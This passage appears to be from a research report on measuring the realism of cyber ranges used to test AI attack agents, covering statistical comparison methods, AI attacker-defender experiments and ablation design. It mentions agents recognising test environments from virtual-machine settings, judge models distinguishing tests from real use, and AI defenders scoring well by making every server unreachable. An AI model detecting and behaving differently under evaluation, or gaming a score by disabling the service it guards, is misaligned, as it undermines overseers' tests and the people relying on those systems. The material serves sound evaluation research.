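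A similar problem arose with the simulated office users in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Their activity resembled the CERT logs in some respects but differed from the Los Alamos logs on every measure. The paper attributes this difference to automated accounts among the Los Alamos users. Activity there fell by only about a third at weekends, and on most days an account touched six or more machines. The resemblance to CERT is weak evidence that the simulated users behave like real office workers, because the CERT logs are themselves artificial. The difference from Los Alamos isn't clearly a failure either, since a builder who wants to imitate only people should first remove the automated accounts from the baseline.

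The comparison of daily rhythms was also lenient. Los Alamos doesn't publish the hour at which its logs begin, so the researchers shifted the daily curves to get the best fit, which meant the score didn't depend on when the simulated staff started work.

Data from real people can also be a poor reference. The student contest that Yu and colleagues used for comparison produced activity throughout the 24-hour day, so a range that matched it would have staff working at all hours.

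Layeghy and colleagues handled the choice of reference sensibly by picking two very different real networks and plotting each testbed's distance from one against its distance from the other.

### Features that match one at a time

Comparing features one at a time, like using published averages, hides how weaknesses combine. Suppose half of the bank's servers lack an important patch and half hold an administrator's credentials. The share of servers with both weaknesses is 25% if the two are unrelated, 0% if administrators never sign in to unpatched servers, and 50% if they sign in only to unpatched servers.

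If each weakness is as common in the range as in the bank, the distance between them is 0 on both features in all three cases. But if 25% of the range's servers have both weaknesses and none of the bank's do, the total variation distance between their distributions of combinations is 0.5. An intruder who needs both weaknesses on one machine would find two such servers in a range of eight, but none in the bank.

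Comparing combinations directly works for two features but not for many. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so nearly all would be empty in a 20-machine range. A builder could instead compare only the few combinations that matter to an attack.

### Training a classifier to tell range from reality

A classifier can compare many features at once. The builder mixes records from the range with the same number from a real network, trains the classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. If it is right only about half the time, it has found no usable difference. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas and Wasserman, 2016) points out that checking a classifier against random guessing implicitly tests whether two samples come from the same distribution. The paper found that in a simple case this indirect test is about as sensitive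 as any test could be.

For a single feature, if the total variation distance is d, the best possible classifier is right (1 + d)/2 of the time. Given one machine's software generation, it could correctly guess whether the machine came from range A or the bank 55% of the time, and whether it came from range B or the bank 70% of the time.

The amount of data determines whether a given accuracy is convincing. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), if there is no real difference and the test uses n records, the accuracy is roughly normally distributed with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). The table shows the accuracy needed for significance at the 5% level.

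| Records in the test | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 51% |

A range could therefore pass because the builder supplied very little data, or fail because of a trivial difference that shows up in 10,000 records. The classifier's accuracy is more informative than whether the range passes. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a related figure, the probability that the classifier gives a random real record a higher score than a random synthetic one, where 0.5 is ideal. Small ranges are a particular problem because records from the same machine resemble one another. A 20-machine range may produce thousands of log records, but they count for much less than thousands of independent ones.

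Another weakness is that a classifier doesn't separate differences that matter from those that don't. It might identify every machine in a range from a setting that only virtual machines have. That setting might have no effect on an attack, although an AI agent could use it to recognise that it is being tested.

The features that a classifier relies on can still help the range's builder. Lamp and colleagues used them to choose new settings, which raised their simulated staff's scores. But the scores came from the same classifiers that the features were taken from. A new classifier trained on the changed behaviour would have been a harder test.

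A language model can also judge realism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on simulated tests of whether AI models misbehave, not on cyber ranges. The judge sees a transcript of a test and a transcript of real use, and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. Ordinary tests had a win rate of 10% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 2% with Claude Opus 4.8.

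Some real transcripts look more realistic than others, so 50% isn't always the right target. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) builds tests that continue real work sessions, and also measures the win rate of each original session. If a test has a win rate of 35% and the real session it continues has a win rate of 40%, the test is only five points below its source. A range builder could do the same with folders of files or a day's logs. Like other believability tests, this would measure realism, not fidelity.

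### Comparing how the range behaves

A range can have the right software and still behave differently from what it represents. One possible cause is running too many virtual machines on one computer, which Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022) tested at Sandia National Laboratories in *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics*. In their main scenario, an intruder scans 24 machines until an intrusion detector raises an alert, and they recorded the time to that alert in each run. They ran between one and 50 copies of the network at once, with about 400 runs at each of eight settings, and used the runs with one copy at a time as the baseline.

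Tukey's test compares the average result at every pair of settings and gives each pair a p-value, which is low if chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. In this test, alert times with 20, 33 and 50 parallel copies differed significantly from the baseline, but those with 10 or fewer did not. With 50 copies, the alerts came later on average and their times varied more.

The Ratio of Acceptability is the share of results that fall inside the middle 95% of the baseline results. For example, if the middle 95% of baseline alerts came after 20 to 24 seconds, and 300 of 400 runs at another setting produced alerts in that window, the ratio for that setting would be 75%. The ratio can reveal problems that don't show up in the average, such as half the alerts coming too early and half too late. But it can also overstate a range's realism. A range whose alert always came after exactly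 22 seconds would score 100%, higher than the baseline's own 95%, although its results didn't vary at all.

The number of copies that can run before results drift depends on the scenario and the hardware. A second scenario had only four virtual machines, and its results didn't change with the number of copies until the researchers halved the computer's processing power. Then they again drifted at about 20 copies. Thorpe and colleagues also got markedly different results from physical computers that should have been nearly identical. An evaluator who runs many AI agents in parallel would therefore have to repeat the check on their own hardware, because a slow detector might otherwise give some agents more time than others.

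This is verification, because the baseline is the same emulation on a less busy computer. In their slides, Thorpe and colleagues distinguish resource realism (the computer has enough capacity) from timing realism (events happen at the expected rate) and traffic realism (the traffic contains the expected data). The study is mainly about resource realism, and a range could have a ratio of 95% without resembling any real network.

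Comparing an emulation with physical machines comes closer to validation. In *Virtually the Same*, Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019) had one machine request web pages from another, first on physical computers and then on virtual ones. They called two averages similar if they differed by no more than 10%, a threshold they described as arbitrary. The table shows some of their results for two kinds of virtual network card: e1000, which imitates a real product, and virtio, which was designed for speed on virtual machines.

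| Measure | Physical | e1000 | virtio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pages per second | 14,420 | 6,476 | 13,590 |
| Large pages per second | 112 | 113 | 113 |
| Packets per large page | 68 | 106 | 77 |
| Variation in delay, large pages (milliseconds) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

With small pages, virtio passes the 10% test and e1000 fails badly, apparently because of a fault in its driver. With large pages, both pass on speed but fail on the number of packets. The e1000 card is closer to the physical machines on variation in delay, and virtio is closer on the other measures. Sandia's software uses e1000 by default, so a builder who never looked at the setting would get the slower card. The measuring tools themselves slowed the physical machines by up to 13%.

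*Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed* (Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues) compares emulated industrial devices with real ones. An intruder scanned 24 electricity substation devices, both in Sandia's emulation and in a laboratory at Texas A&M University, to find out which accepted connections. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times in each place and used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the number of devices found at every second. When the scan always followed the same order and no packets were lost, the results were identical. When the order was random and 10% of packets were lost, the averages differed slightly, but the p-value never fell below 0.05. Huang and colleagues conclude that the emulation is valid for this purpose.

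A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that two distributions are the same, because a small experiment may fail to find the difference. This experiment had 1,000 runs on each side, enough for the test to detect a gap of about six percentage points between the cumulative distributions. With ten runs on each side, a gap of 60 points could go undetected.

Only four of the 24 devices in the "physical" laboratory were real, however, and software imitated the other 20. The four real devices were the ones that accepted connections, where real hardware was most likely to matter, and the researchers concentrated on them. The experiment also tested only how the devices answered a scan, so it shows little about how emulated devices would behave if an intruder tried to operate them.

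Most builders won't have a physical copy to compare against. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends checking a highly abstract network model against a high-fidelity environment or data from the real problem. Checking a simulation against an emulation is cheaper, but any faults in the emulation carry over.

### Combining experts' ratings

Experts can rate dimensions that have no baseline, as Siaterlis and Genge did on a scale from 1 to 3. To turn several ratings into one score, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, experts do this by comparing the dimensions two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

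Suppose an expert considers permissions twice as important as software, software twice as important as user activity, and permissions four times as important as user activity. The weights are then 4/7 for permissions, 2/7 for software and 1/7 for user activity. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best and calculates a consistency ratio. By convention, the experts should reconsider their comparisons if the ratio is above 0.10.

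*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos et al., 2025) uses this process to score ranges for training people who run critical infrastructure. Its ten criteria include scalability and cost as well as realism. ChatGPT simulated the experts: a range architect, a security engineer, a training coordinator and an operations manager. Realism and fidelity together received 32% of the weight, security and isolation 25%, and training effectiveness 13%. The consistency ratio was 0.07, which shows that the comparisons agreed with one another but not that they were right.

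Kampourakis and colleagues then rated two ranges from 1 to 5 on each criterion. They reported overall scores of 3.28 for PowerCyber, an electricity-grid laboratory with real industrial hardware, and 2.65 for ENIGMA, a software copy of a vehicle's internal network. The published weights and ratings actually give PowerCyber 3.09, which is still the higher score. Swapping the weights for realism and training effectiveness would put ENIGMA ahead, 2.84 to 2.34. A buyer mainly concerned with training could reasonably prefer the swapped weights.

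The ratings have problems too. Neither range's description covers maintenance, yet PowerCyber got 1 for it and ENIGMA got 2. The realism scale gives 1, the lowest rating, to any range without industrial systems, so even a perfect copy of the surveyors' office would get a 1. This rule makes sense for a power company, but it shows that even this scale has a built-in reference population.

Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can't replace experts, that other experts would choose different weights, and that nobody has yet tested the method with human experts. They recommend varying the weights to see whether the ranking changes.

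### What a composite score hides

Most composite scores use weights chosen without much evidence. Experiments that vary one dimension of realism at a time and measure how AI agents' results change could eventually supply better weights.

Even with good weights, an average can hide a low score on one dimension. Suppose a range scores 0.95 for layout, software, accounts and files, and 0.10 for user activity. Its average is 0.78, the same as a range that scores 0.78 on everything, but it would be useless for testing whether an agent can hide. The geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low scores, would be about 0.61, and the minimum would be 0.10. Whoever designs the score therefore has to choose a rule for combining the dimensions as well as their weights.

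A composite score can also include things that have little to do with fidelity. *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (2026) gives its synthetic traffic an overall quality score of 88.2% and says this confirms high fidelity. The score covers the number of records and the balance between categories as well as statistical similarity, so part of it seems to come from generating the right amount of traffic. Topirceanu, Udrescu and Vladutiu (2013), in *Network Fidelity*, proposed a single number for graphs that combines several standard measurements, and tried it on social networks. Someone could apply it to a directory's permissions, but the number alone wouldn't show whether the mismatch was in the number of groups or in the routes to Domain Admins.

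Once a score matters, builders will also try to raise it. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this deliberately by having a copy of the tested model criticise the draft and pick the most realistic version before each step of a test. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. But the tests also strayed further from their intended purpose, especially when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the feedback. Its criticisms mentioned the test's specific aim 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8.

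The builder of a cyber range would face the same temptation. The easiest way to make a network look ordinary might be to remove the planted route or the software that records what the agent does, but the range would then be useless for the test. Keeping some of the real data secret would at least stop builders from fitting a range to the data used to score it, although they could still neglect whatever the score doesn't measure.

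### A profile with a named population

The argument for a single number is that it helps people make decisions. A buyer comparing ten ranges can't study every directory and log file, and a regulator who wants evaluators to use faithful ranges needs a rule that different inspectors would apply in the same way. Without numbers, every supplier can call its range "high-fidelity", and that label is harder to challenge than a score with a published method, even if the score is flawed.

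Buyers and regulators can make comparisons without a single number, and aviation is moving in that direction. European regulators used to sort flight simulators into fixed types and levels. *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, a page from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes rules introduced in 2026 that apply from April 2028. Each simulator will have a "capability signature" listing the fidelity level of each of its features. According to EASA, the signature also names the aircraft that the device simulates, much as a range's profile should name its reference population. Traficom's *Introduction to EASA NPA 2020-15* explains that the 2020 proposal had 12 features with four possible levels each.

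The signature has no overall score. As EASA describes it, a training provider works out which features a task requires and at what levels, then looks for devices that meet or exceed those levels. A range evaluator could do the same. For example, testing whether an agent can avoid detection might require realistic user activity and tuned monitoring, but only a roughly realistic layout.

The fidelity profile below is for range A, with the bank as its reference population. All the figures are invented.

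| Fidelity dimension | Measure | Range A | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software versions | Distance from the bank's shares | 0.10 | 0.11 for 20 of its own machines |
| Weaknesses | Servers with a missing patch and administrator credentials | 25% | 0% |
| Accounts | Ordinary users with a route to top privilege | 50% | 2% |
| User activity | Gini coefficient | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defensive tooling | Alerts per 20 machines on a day without an attack | 0 | 12 |
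| Files | Wiki pages that are out of date | 10% | Not measured |

The profile shows that range A copies the bank's software well but its accounts poorly. An agent's success there would be weak evidence about the bank, because most of the bank's users have no route to top privilege. The last row has no baseline, but it is worth keeping so that readers know nobody has checked.

A profile should also show how the builder got each figure. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) has a checklist for simulations that includes stating the population the model represents, giving the source of each parameter, and analyzing how much the assumed parameters affect the results. Most of the checklist would apply to ranges without changes.

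A profile that rates each dimension separately is harder to use than a single score. If one range has more realistic accounts and another has more realistic user activity, neither is more realistic overall, and the buyer has to decide which matters more. A regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer can set a minimum for each dimension, but only for a stated purpose.

The comparison with aviation is also limited because nobody publishes a reference document for a typical bank. A simulator of a particular aircraft has an agreed reference, and its operator has to show that the device stays within set tolerances of it. Two builders of cyber ranges could both name "European banks" as their population but use different baselines, so the distances they report would not be comparable. Until there are shared baselines, builders would have to publish their reference figures along with the profile.

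## Which kinds of realism change what AI agents achieve?

Active defenders probably change AI agents' results more than any other kind of realism, although the evidence comes from very few runs. Extra machines lower agents' success rates modestly, and simulated staff seem to matter mainly when someone is watching for an intruder. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of how realistic permissions, files or patching affect agents.

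A controlled test here means an ablation, which changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. Suppose an agent takes over the surveyors' office in six of ten runs, but in only three of ten after the builders add simulated staff. If the builders changed nothing else, either the staff or chance lowered the score. If they also installed newer software and redrew the subnets, we can't tell which change, if any, lowered it.

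### Comparisons between different ranges

Results from two different ranges can show that one is harder, but not why. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports 20 attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 on two commercial exercise networks, one that imitates a company and one that is a military exercise with two organisations. On each network, the model imitated each of five known hacking groups against each of two AI defenders. It compromised the company network in all ten attempts and the military one in none.

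If the two networks were equally hard, a split this extreme would occur about once in 92,000 times. They clearly differ in difficulty, but also in many features. They are apparently the same two networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attacked earlier. That team found factory passwords on the company's monitoring system. The military network had stronger passwords, limits on repeated sign-in attempts and two separate directory services.

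We also can't tell whether the defenders caused the ten failures on the military network. Every run had a defender, and the sessions lasted about six hours, while the same model had needed about 48 hours to take over the undefended network.

AISI's ranges don't separate the causes either. Zero Energy has no intentionally planted route, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but it also differs from The Last Ones in its defences, layout and objective. The eight ranges in *AgentCyberRange* vary even more, in size, layout, software and the techniques they require. The best agents took over nearly everything in some of them and got no further than the entry point in others, but eight ranges are too few to work out which of these differences was responsible.

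In the most faithful test, Lin and colleagues ran agents on a university's working network of about 8,000 machines, where their own system, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten professionals. They had no second network for comparison, so it is also unclear here whether the network's size, old machines or real users helped or hindered the agents. The defences weren't fully realistic, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Participants had up to ten hours of active work, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. Lin and colleagues also say their samples were too small for reliable hypothesis tests.

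They plan to build runnable replicas of such environments. Their planned ablations concern the agents, but they could also use a replica to remove network features one at a time.

### The same network with and without defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work.

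The first tests used two MHBench networks, one with six hosts and one with 30. In each 60-minute session, the attacker tried to capture a flag, or marker, on every target. The researchers tried three arrangements of defenders. The table gives the number of flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | Six-host network | 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the host |
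| One defender on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender with control of every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's introduction describes a fall in the attacker's success from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the attacker captured only 67% of the flags on the larger network when it was undefended. The paper counts every flag the attacker missed as a success for the defender. A defender on a database server that the attacker never reached therefore gets a 33% success rate, the same as having no defender.

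The two zeros on the 30-host network also depend on the defenders setting the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. No company could do this, because its customers would lose access to the website too. The range had no customers or staff, and the score didn't penalise the defenders for making the servers unreachable. The result shows that defenders can stop an intruder if they may switch everything off, but defenders who had to keep the business running would probably have stopped fewer attacks.

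The second set of tests used the two commercial networks. Defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network. The table lists every session.

| Network | Defender | Length of session | Hosts taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
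| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Military | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22 h 18 min | All 15, plus one outside the planned network |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

Each defended condition had a single session, which the researchers compared with the best undefended one. By that comparison, the company network result fell from 11 hosts to six and the attack took three times as long. But the first undefended session also ended with six hosts, partly because some workstations crashed. On the military network, the undefended total of 16 hosts came from four sessions that seem to have built on one another. The undefended session closest in length to the defended ones captured three hosts, so the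 fairest comparison is three hosts undefended against zero defended.

The weaker defender, alias2-mini, made no difference on the company network. It noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours, but it changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour. On the military network, it put firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack. The network's existing protections seem to have kept the intruder out, so anyone who saw only the score would have wrongly credited alias2-mini.

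Defensive tooling can also help an attacker. On the company network, the defender running Claude Opus 4.6 changed all the domain passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. That system had logged the new passwords, and the attacker found them there. In the later experiments by Balassone and colleagues, attackers took over the defender's machine-management software in eight of the ten attacks on the company network. Adding monitoring to a range may therefore add a weakness as well as a defence.

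Another problem arose in an early session, when the attacker and the defender shared a computer and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then separated the two, but the episode shows that an ablation can easily change more than the experimenter intended.

The paper declares no competing interests, but its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the agent software used in the tests, and for CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises like the two commercial ones. The paper's main argument, that existing ranges are becoming too easy and need AI defenders, would benefit both companies. The researchers write that the results vary too much for single runs to be conclusive, and that their noisy attacker probably made the defenders look better at detection than they were. Ideally, an independent group would repeat the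 experiment, which is possible on the two MHBench networks because that platform is open-source.

### Simulated staff

The best-controlled experiment on simulated staff measured automated defenders, not AI attackers. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour episodes on their 37-machine network. For each episode, they randomly chose whether to include simulated staff, which of two attacker settings to use, and which machines, if any, to leave out. The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that doesn't use a language model. Lore ignored machines off the fastest route to its goal on its focused setting and chose targets more randomly on its exploring setting.

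One of the four defenders did nothing, one followed a fixed rule, and the researchers had trained the other two by reinforcement learning. Each combination of defender, attacker setting and staff had about eight episodes. The score added up the damage from the attack and the disruption the defender caused by shutting down or isolating machines.

In an analysis of variance, the attacker's setting explained more of the variation in scores than any other factor, for every defender. Leaving out machines made no significant difference. Simulated staff mattered in most cases, but how much depended on the attacker. The staff raised the total costs of the three active defenders by 80% to 109% against the focused attacker, but by only 5% to 14% against the exploring one. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the exploring attacker was already setting off alerts on staff computers, so the staff added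 little.

The table shows only the damage from the attack, which is closer to what an evaluator of attacking agents would measure.

| Defender | Focused attacker, no staff | Focused attacker, staff | Exploring attacker, no staff | Exploring attacker, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 931 | 1,479 | 1,344 | 2,050 |
| Trained | 816 | 1,435 | 918 | 1,815 |
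| Trained with false alerts | 1,673 | 1,655 | 3,816 | 3,032 |

With no defender, staff changed the damage by only about 1%. With the fixed-rule defender or the first trained one, staff raised it by 53% to 98%, perhaps because the defender was responding to false alerts while the attacker continued. The defender trained with false alerts didn't have this problem. With that defender, staff reduced the damage by 21% in one case, but results varied so much between episodes that the drop probably means little.

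This suggests that simulated staff would make little difference to an agent's score on an undefended range just by hiding its activity. The finding may not fully apply to language models. An AI agent could read the staff's new emails or wait for an administrator to sign in, so staff might affect its score even without a defender.

### Machines and services that lead nowhere

In *AgentCyberRange*, 113 of the 156 hosts play no part in the attack route. Six AI systems attacked each range three times, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours. The best, GPT-5.5, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average, and the other five between 5.7% and 15.0%. The researchers report that agents wasted many steps on hosts without an exploitable weakness, and that this slowed them significantly. They don't report how many steps, and they didn't run the same ranges without those hosts, so the size of the effect is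 unknown.

*RangeFactory* did include that control, and its four models each lost about ten percentage points between the smallest networks and the largest.

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of extra services on a single machine. It used machines with one vulnerable service and zero, one, three, five or seven harmless ones. An agent received only the address range and had to take control of the machine. The table combines the results for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B in two agent systems, the researchers' own TermiAgent and the earlier VulnBot. It omits a fourth model because that model's published figures don't add up to the reported total.

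| Harmless services | TermiAgent | VulnBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 of 90 (42%) | 4 of 90 (4%) |
| 1 | 72 of 150 (48%) | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| 3 | 72 of 150 (48%) | 5 of 150 (3%) |
| 5 | 72 of 150 (48%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |
| 7 | 83 of 150 (55%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |

VulnBot did worse as the number of services rose, but it succeeded so rarely that a few lucky runs could explain the pattern. TermiAgent did slightly better, though clutter is unlikely to have helped it. The most likely explanation is that the researchers drew a separate random sample of 50 machines for each level above zero, so some levels may have had easier flaws. Testing the same flaws at every level would have avoided this problem.

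The scoring may also have hidden a real decline, because each agent had five attempts at a machine and needed only one success. If clutter lowered the chance of success on each attempt from 40% to 25%, the chance of at least one success in five would fall only from 92% to 76%.

Mai and colleagues also switched off the part of TermiAgent that picks out relevant notes from its memory, and its successes with Qwen3-30B fell from 118 to 39. This shows that memory matters a lot, but not that it matters more on machines with more services. TermiAgent lost about 55% of its successes on machines with eight services, compared with about 72% on the simpler machines. Mai and colleagues conclude that memory is critical in complex settings, noting that the eight-service machines had the largest number of losses, nearly 20, but TermiAgent also had the most successes to lose there, with 36.

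### Why hints aren't a test of fidelity

*AgentCyberRange* also varied how much help agents received. At the lowest level, they got only the address of the entry point. The middle level added a map of the internal network, and the highest added information about specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or the location of leaked passwords. The highest level raised GPT-5.5's average by about 15 percentage points, or from about 13 to 19 tasks if there were 41 in total. Several agents gained little from the map alone.

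Giving agents less guidance can have an even larger effect. When Mai and colleagues cut the instructions for 33 security puzzles down to the address range and the objective, TermiAgent's successes fell from 15 to 8 with one model and from 15 to 10 with another. VulnBot's fell from 9 to 3 and from 7 to 2.

These experiments change what the agent knows but keep every host, file and account on the network the same. So they show how a well-informed intruder, such as a former employee, would compare with a stranger, but not how either would do on a more realistic network. A hint also removes several difficulties at once. An agent that learns the name of a flaw and the host that has it no longer has to search for the host or recognise the flaw.

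Hints can still help explain a fidelity effect. An evaluator could test agents with and without off-path hosts, and with and without hints. If the extra hosts lowered scores only for agents without hints, the cause would be the added searching. If they lowered scores for both groups, the cause would be something else, such as a longer record of the run crowding out useful details.

### How many runs a proper test needs

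Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten runs without simulated staff and three of ten with them. If the staff had no effect, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 37% of the time. Ten runs per condition are therefore too few to detect even a halving of the success rate.

If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

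(1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rate without the feature | Success rate with it | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 23 |
| 60% | 30% | 42 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |

Fisher's exact test, which gives the 37% figure, is slightly stricter than this formula and would need about 49 runs instead of 42. Detecting a ten-point fall, the effect in *RangeFactory*, takes nearly 400 runs per condition if the two groups of runs are independent. Pairing the runs lowers that number. Each attack chain in *RangeFactory* appeared at all four sizes, so differences in difficulty between chains largely cancelled out.

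Detecting a very large effect takes few runs. If every undefended run succeeds and every defended run fails, four of each are enough (a p-value of about 0.03). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could therefore have made their most striking result much firmer with three more pairs of sessions. Counting the 30 flags as separate observations would not replace those sessions, because one firewall rule can protect every flag at once.

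The cost depends on the range. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per run on Zero Energy, 84 runs would cost about $14,000 and take nearly 1,300 hours, or 54 days if run one at a time. The model has succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so that range would suit a test of features that make attacks harder, but it couldn't show the effect of features that make them easier.

Evaluators can use fewer runs if they measure time or the number of steps as well as success. About 16 runs per condition are enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation in either measure. Evaluators would have to include failed runs, for example by treating them as longer than the time limit, because leaving them out would remove the slowest attempts from the comparison.

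The rest of the design is mostly a matter of care:

- Every run should start from the same saved copy of the range, with the condition chosen at random. Nyberg and colleagues did both, and waited half an hour after each restoration for the network to settle.
- The agent's instructions shouldn't reveal the condition. *ATOBench* (2026), which compares a penetration-testing agent's behaviour under clean and deceptive conditions, doesn't tell it where the deception is, what form it takes or how strong it is.
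- The evaluator should decide in advance what to do with spoilt runs. On one commercial lab, eight of the ten runs by Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because of dropped connections and similar faults, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.
- The experiment should include a simple control. For several rounds, a fault in Lore meant that it was barely attacking, and Nyberg and colleagues thought their defenders were blocking it. They found the fault only when a defender that did nothing scored just as well. After that, they began each day with an undefended run.

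If the budget allows, attacking each of 42 different networks once with the feature and once without would give a better estimate of the feature's general effect than 42 runs per condition on one network.

### Interactions and testing several features at once

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | No simulated staff | Simulated staff |
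|---|---|---|
| No defender | 60% | 60% |
| AI defender | 20% | 45% |

Adding staff raises the agent's success rate by 25 points when a defender is present and makes no difference otherwise. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 25 points. An evaluator who tested staff only on an undefended range would conclude that they don't matter, and one who tested defenders only on a range without staff would conclude that a defender cuts success by 40 points, although the cut is only 15 points when staff are present. The damage figures from Nyberg and colleagues follow the same pattern for two of the three active defenders.

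Testing features one at a time can't reveal how they interact, so a better design combines them. Five features that can each be on or off, such as extra hosts, ordinary files, simulated staff, an AI defender and recent patches, make 32 combinations. A half-fraction design uses 16 of them, for example those with an odd number of features on. Each feature is then on in eight combinations and off in the other eight, and within each group of eight, every other feature is on in four and off in four.

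Running each combination six times takes 96 runs and lets the evaluator compare 48 runs with each feature on against 48 with it off. Five separate experiments with 42 runs per condition would take 420 runs, or 252 if they shared a baseline.

A half-fraction tests only half of the possible combinations, so it can't separate the effect of one feature from a joint interaction among the other four, or the interaction of two features from one among the other three. Researchers usually assume that interactions among three or more features are small. That seems reasonable for cyber ranges too, but nobody has checked.

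Five tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false finding. Using a 1% level for each test would raise the runs needed per condition from 42 to 63, which eight runs of each combination (128 in all) would cover. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single feature's effect of the same size, so an experiment of this size would find only very large interactions.

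The setting chosen for each feature also matters. If the AI defender stops every attack, the agent will fail whatever the other features are, and the half of the runs that include the defender won't show what those features do. The evaluator could avoid this by choosing a defender that the agent beats about half the time in a pilot test.

### How strong is the evidence for each dimension?

The table ranks the fidelity dimensions by how strong the evidence is that they change results, not by how large the effect is. As far as published work shows, no controlled experiment has tested the dimensions at the bottom on an attacking AI agent.

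| Rank | Dimension | Best evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of off-path hosts | *RangeFactory*, with the same attack chains at four sizes | Success fell by about ten points from 7 to 50 hosts | Agents already knew the layout, and runs lasted at most an hour |
| 2 | Active defenders | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, on the same networks with and without defenders | Anything from no effect to complete prevention | One result per defended condition, and defenders could cut off every server |
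| 3 | User activity | Nyberg and colleagues, with 134 randomised episodes | More damage with two of three active defenders, none without a defender | The attacker wasn't a language model |
| 4 | Harmless services on the same host | Mai and colleagues, at five levels | No clear effect | Different samples of flaws at each level |
| Never tested | Accounts and permissions | Algorithms on directory graphs | – | No agents |
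| Never tested | Ordinary files and credential artifacts | None | – | – |
| Never tested | Software versions and patching | None | – | – |
| Never tested | Configuration drift and leftover accounts | None | – | – |
| Never tested | Cloud accounts | None | – | – |
| Never tested | Planted or natural weaknesses | Comparisons between different ranges | – | Many other differences |

Extra hosts may not belong above defenders in this ranking. Defenders had a much larger effect in some sessions than extra hosts did in any experiment, and a competent defender very probably makes some difference. But *RangeFactory* ran hundreds of attack chains at each size and found the same fall in four models, while any estimate of the defenders' effect is still close to a guess. The evidence on defenders also covers only one end of the scale of defences, and nobody seems to have tested the same range at every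 level of defence, from none to active response.

User activity ranks third because the experiment that tested it was well designed but did not use a language model as the attacker. Repeating the experiment on the same network with a language model would be the simplest way to settle whether the finding applies to AI agents.

The effect of realistic files is untested, but there is one piece of indirect evidence. In the web applications of *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the first page and 11% of those six away. Passwords buried deep in a shared folder might be similarly hard to find. But the deeper flaws may have been harder to find for other reasons, since they were not the same flaws as the shallower ones.

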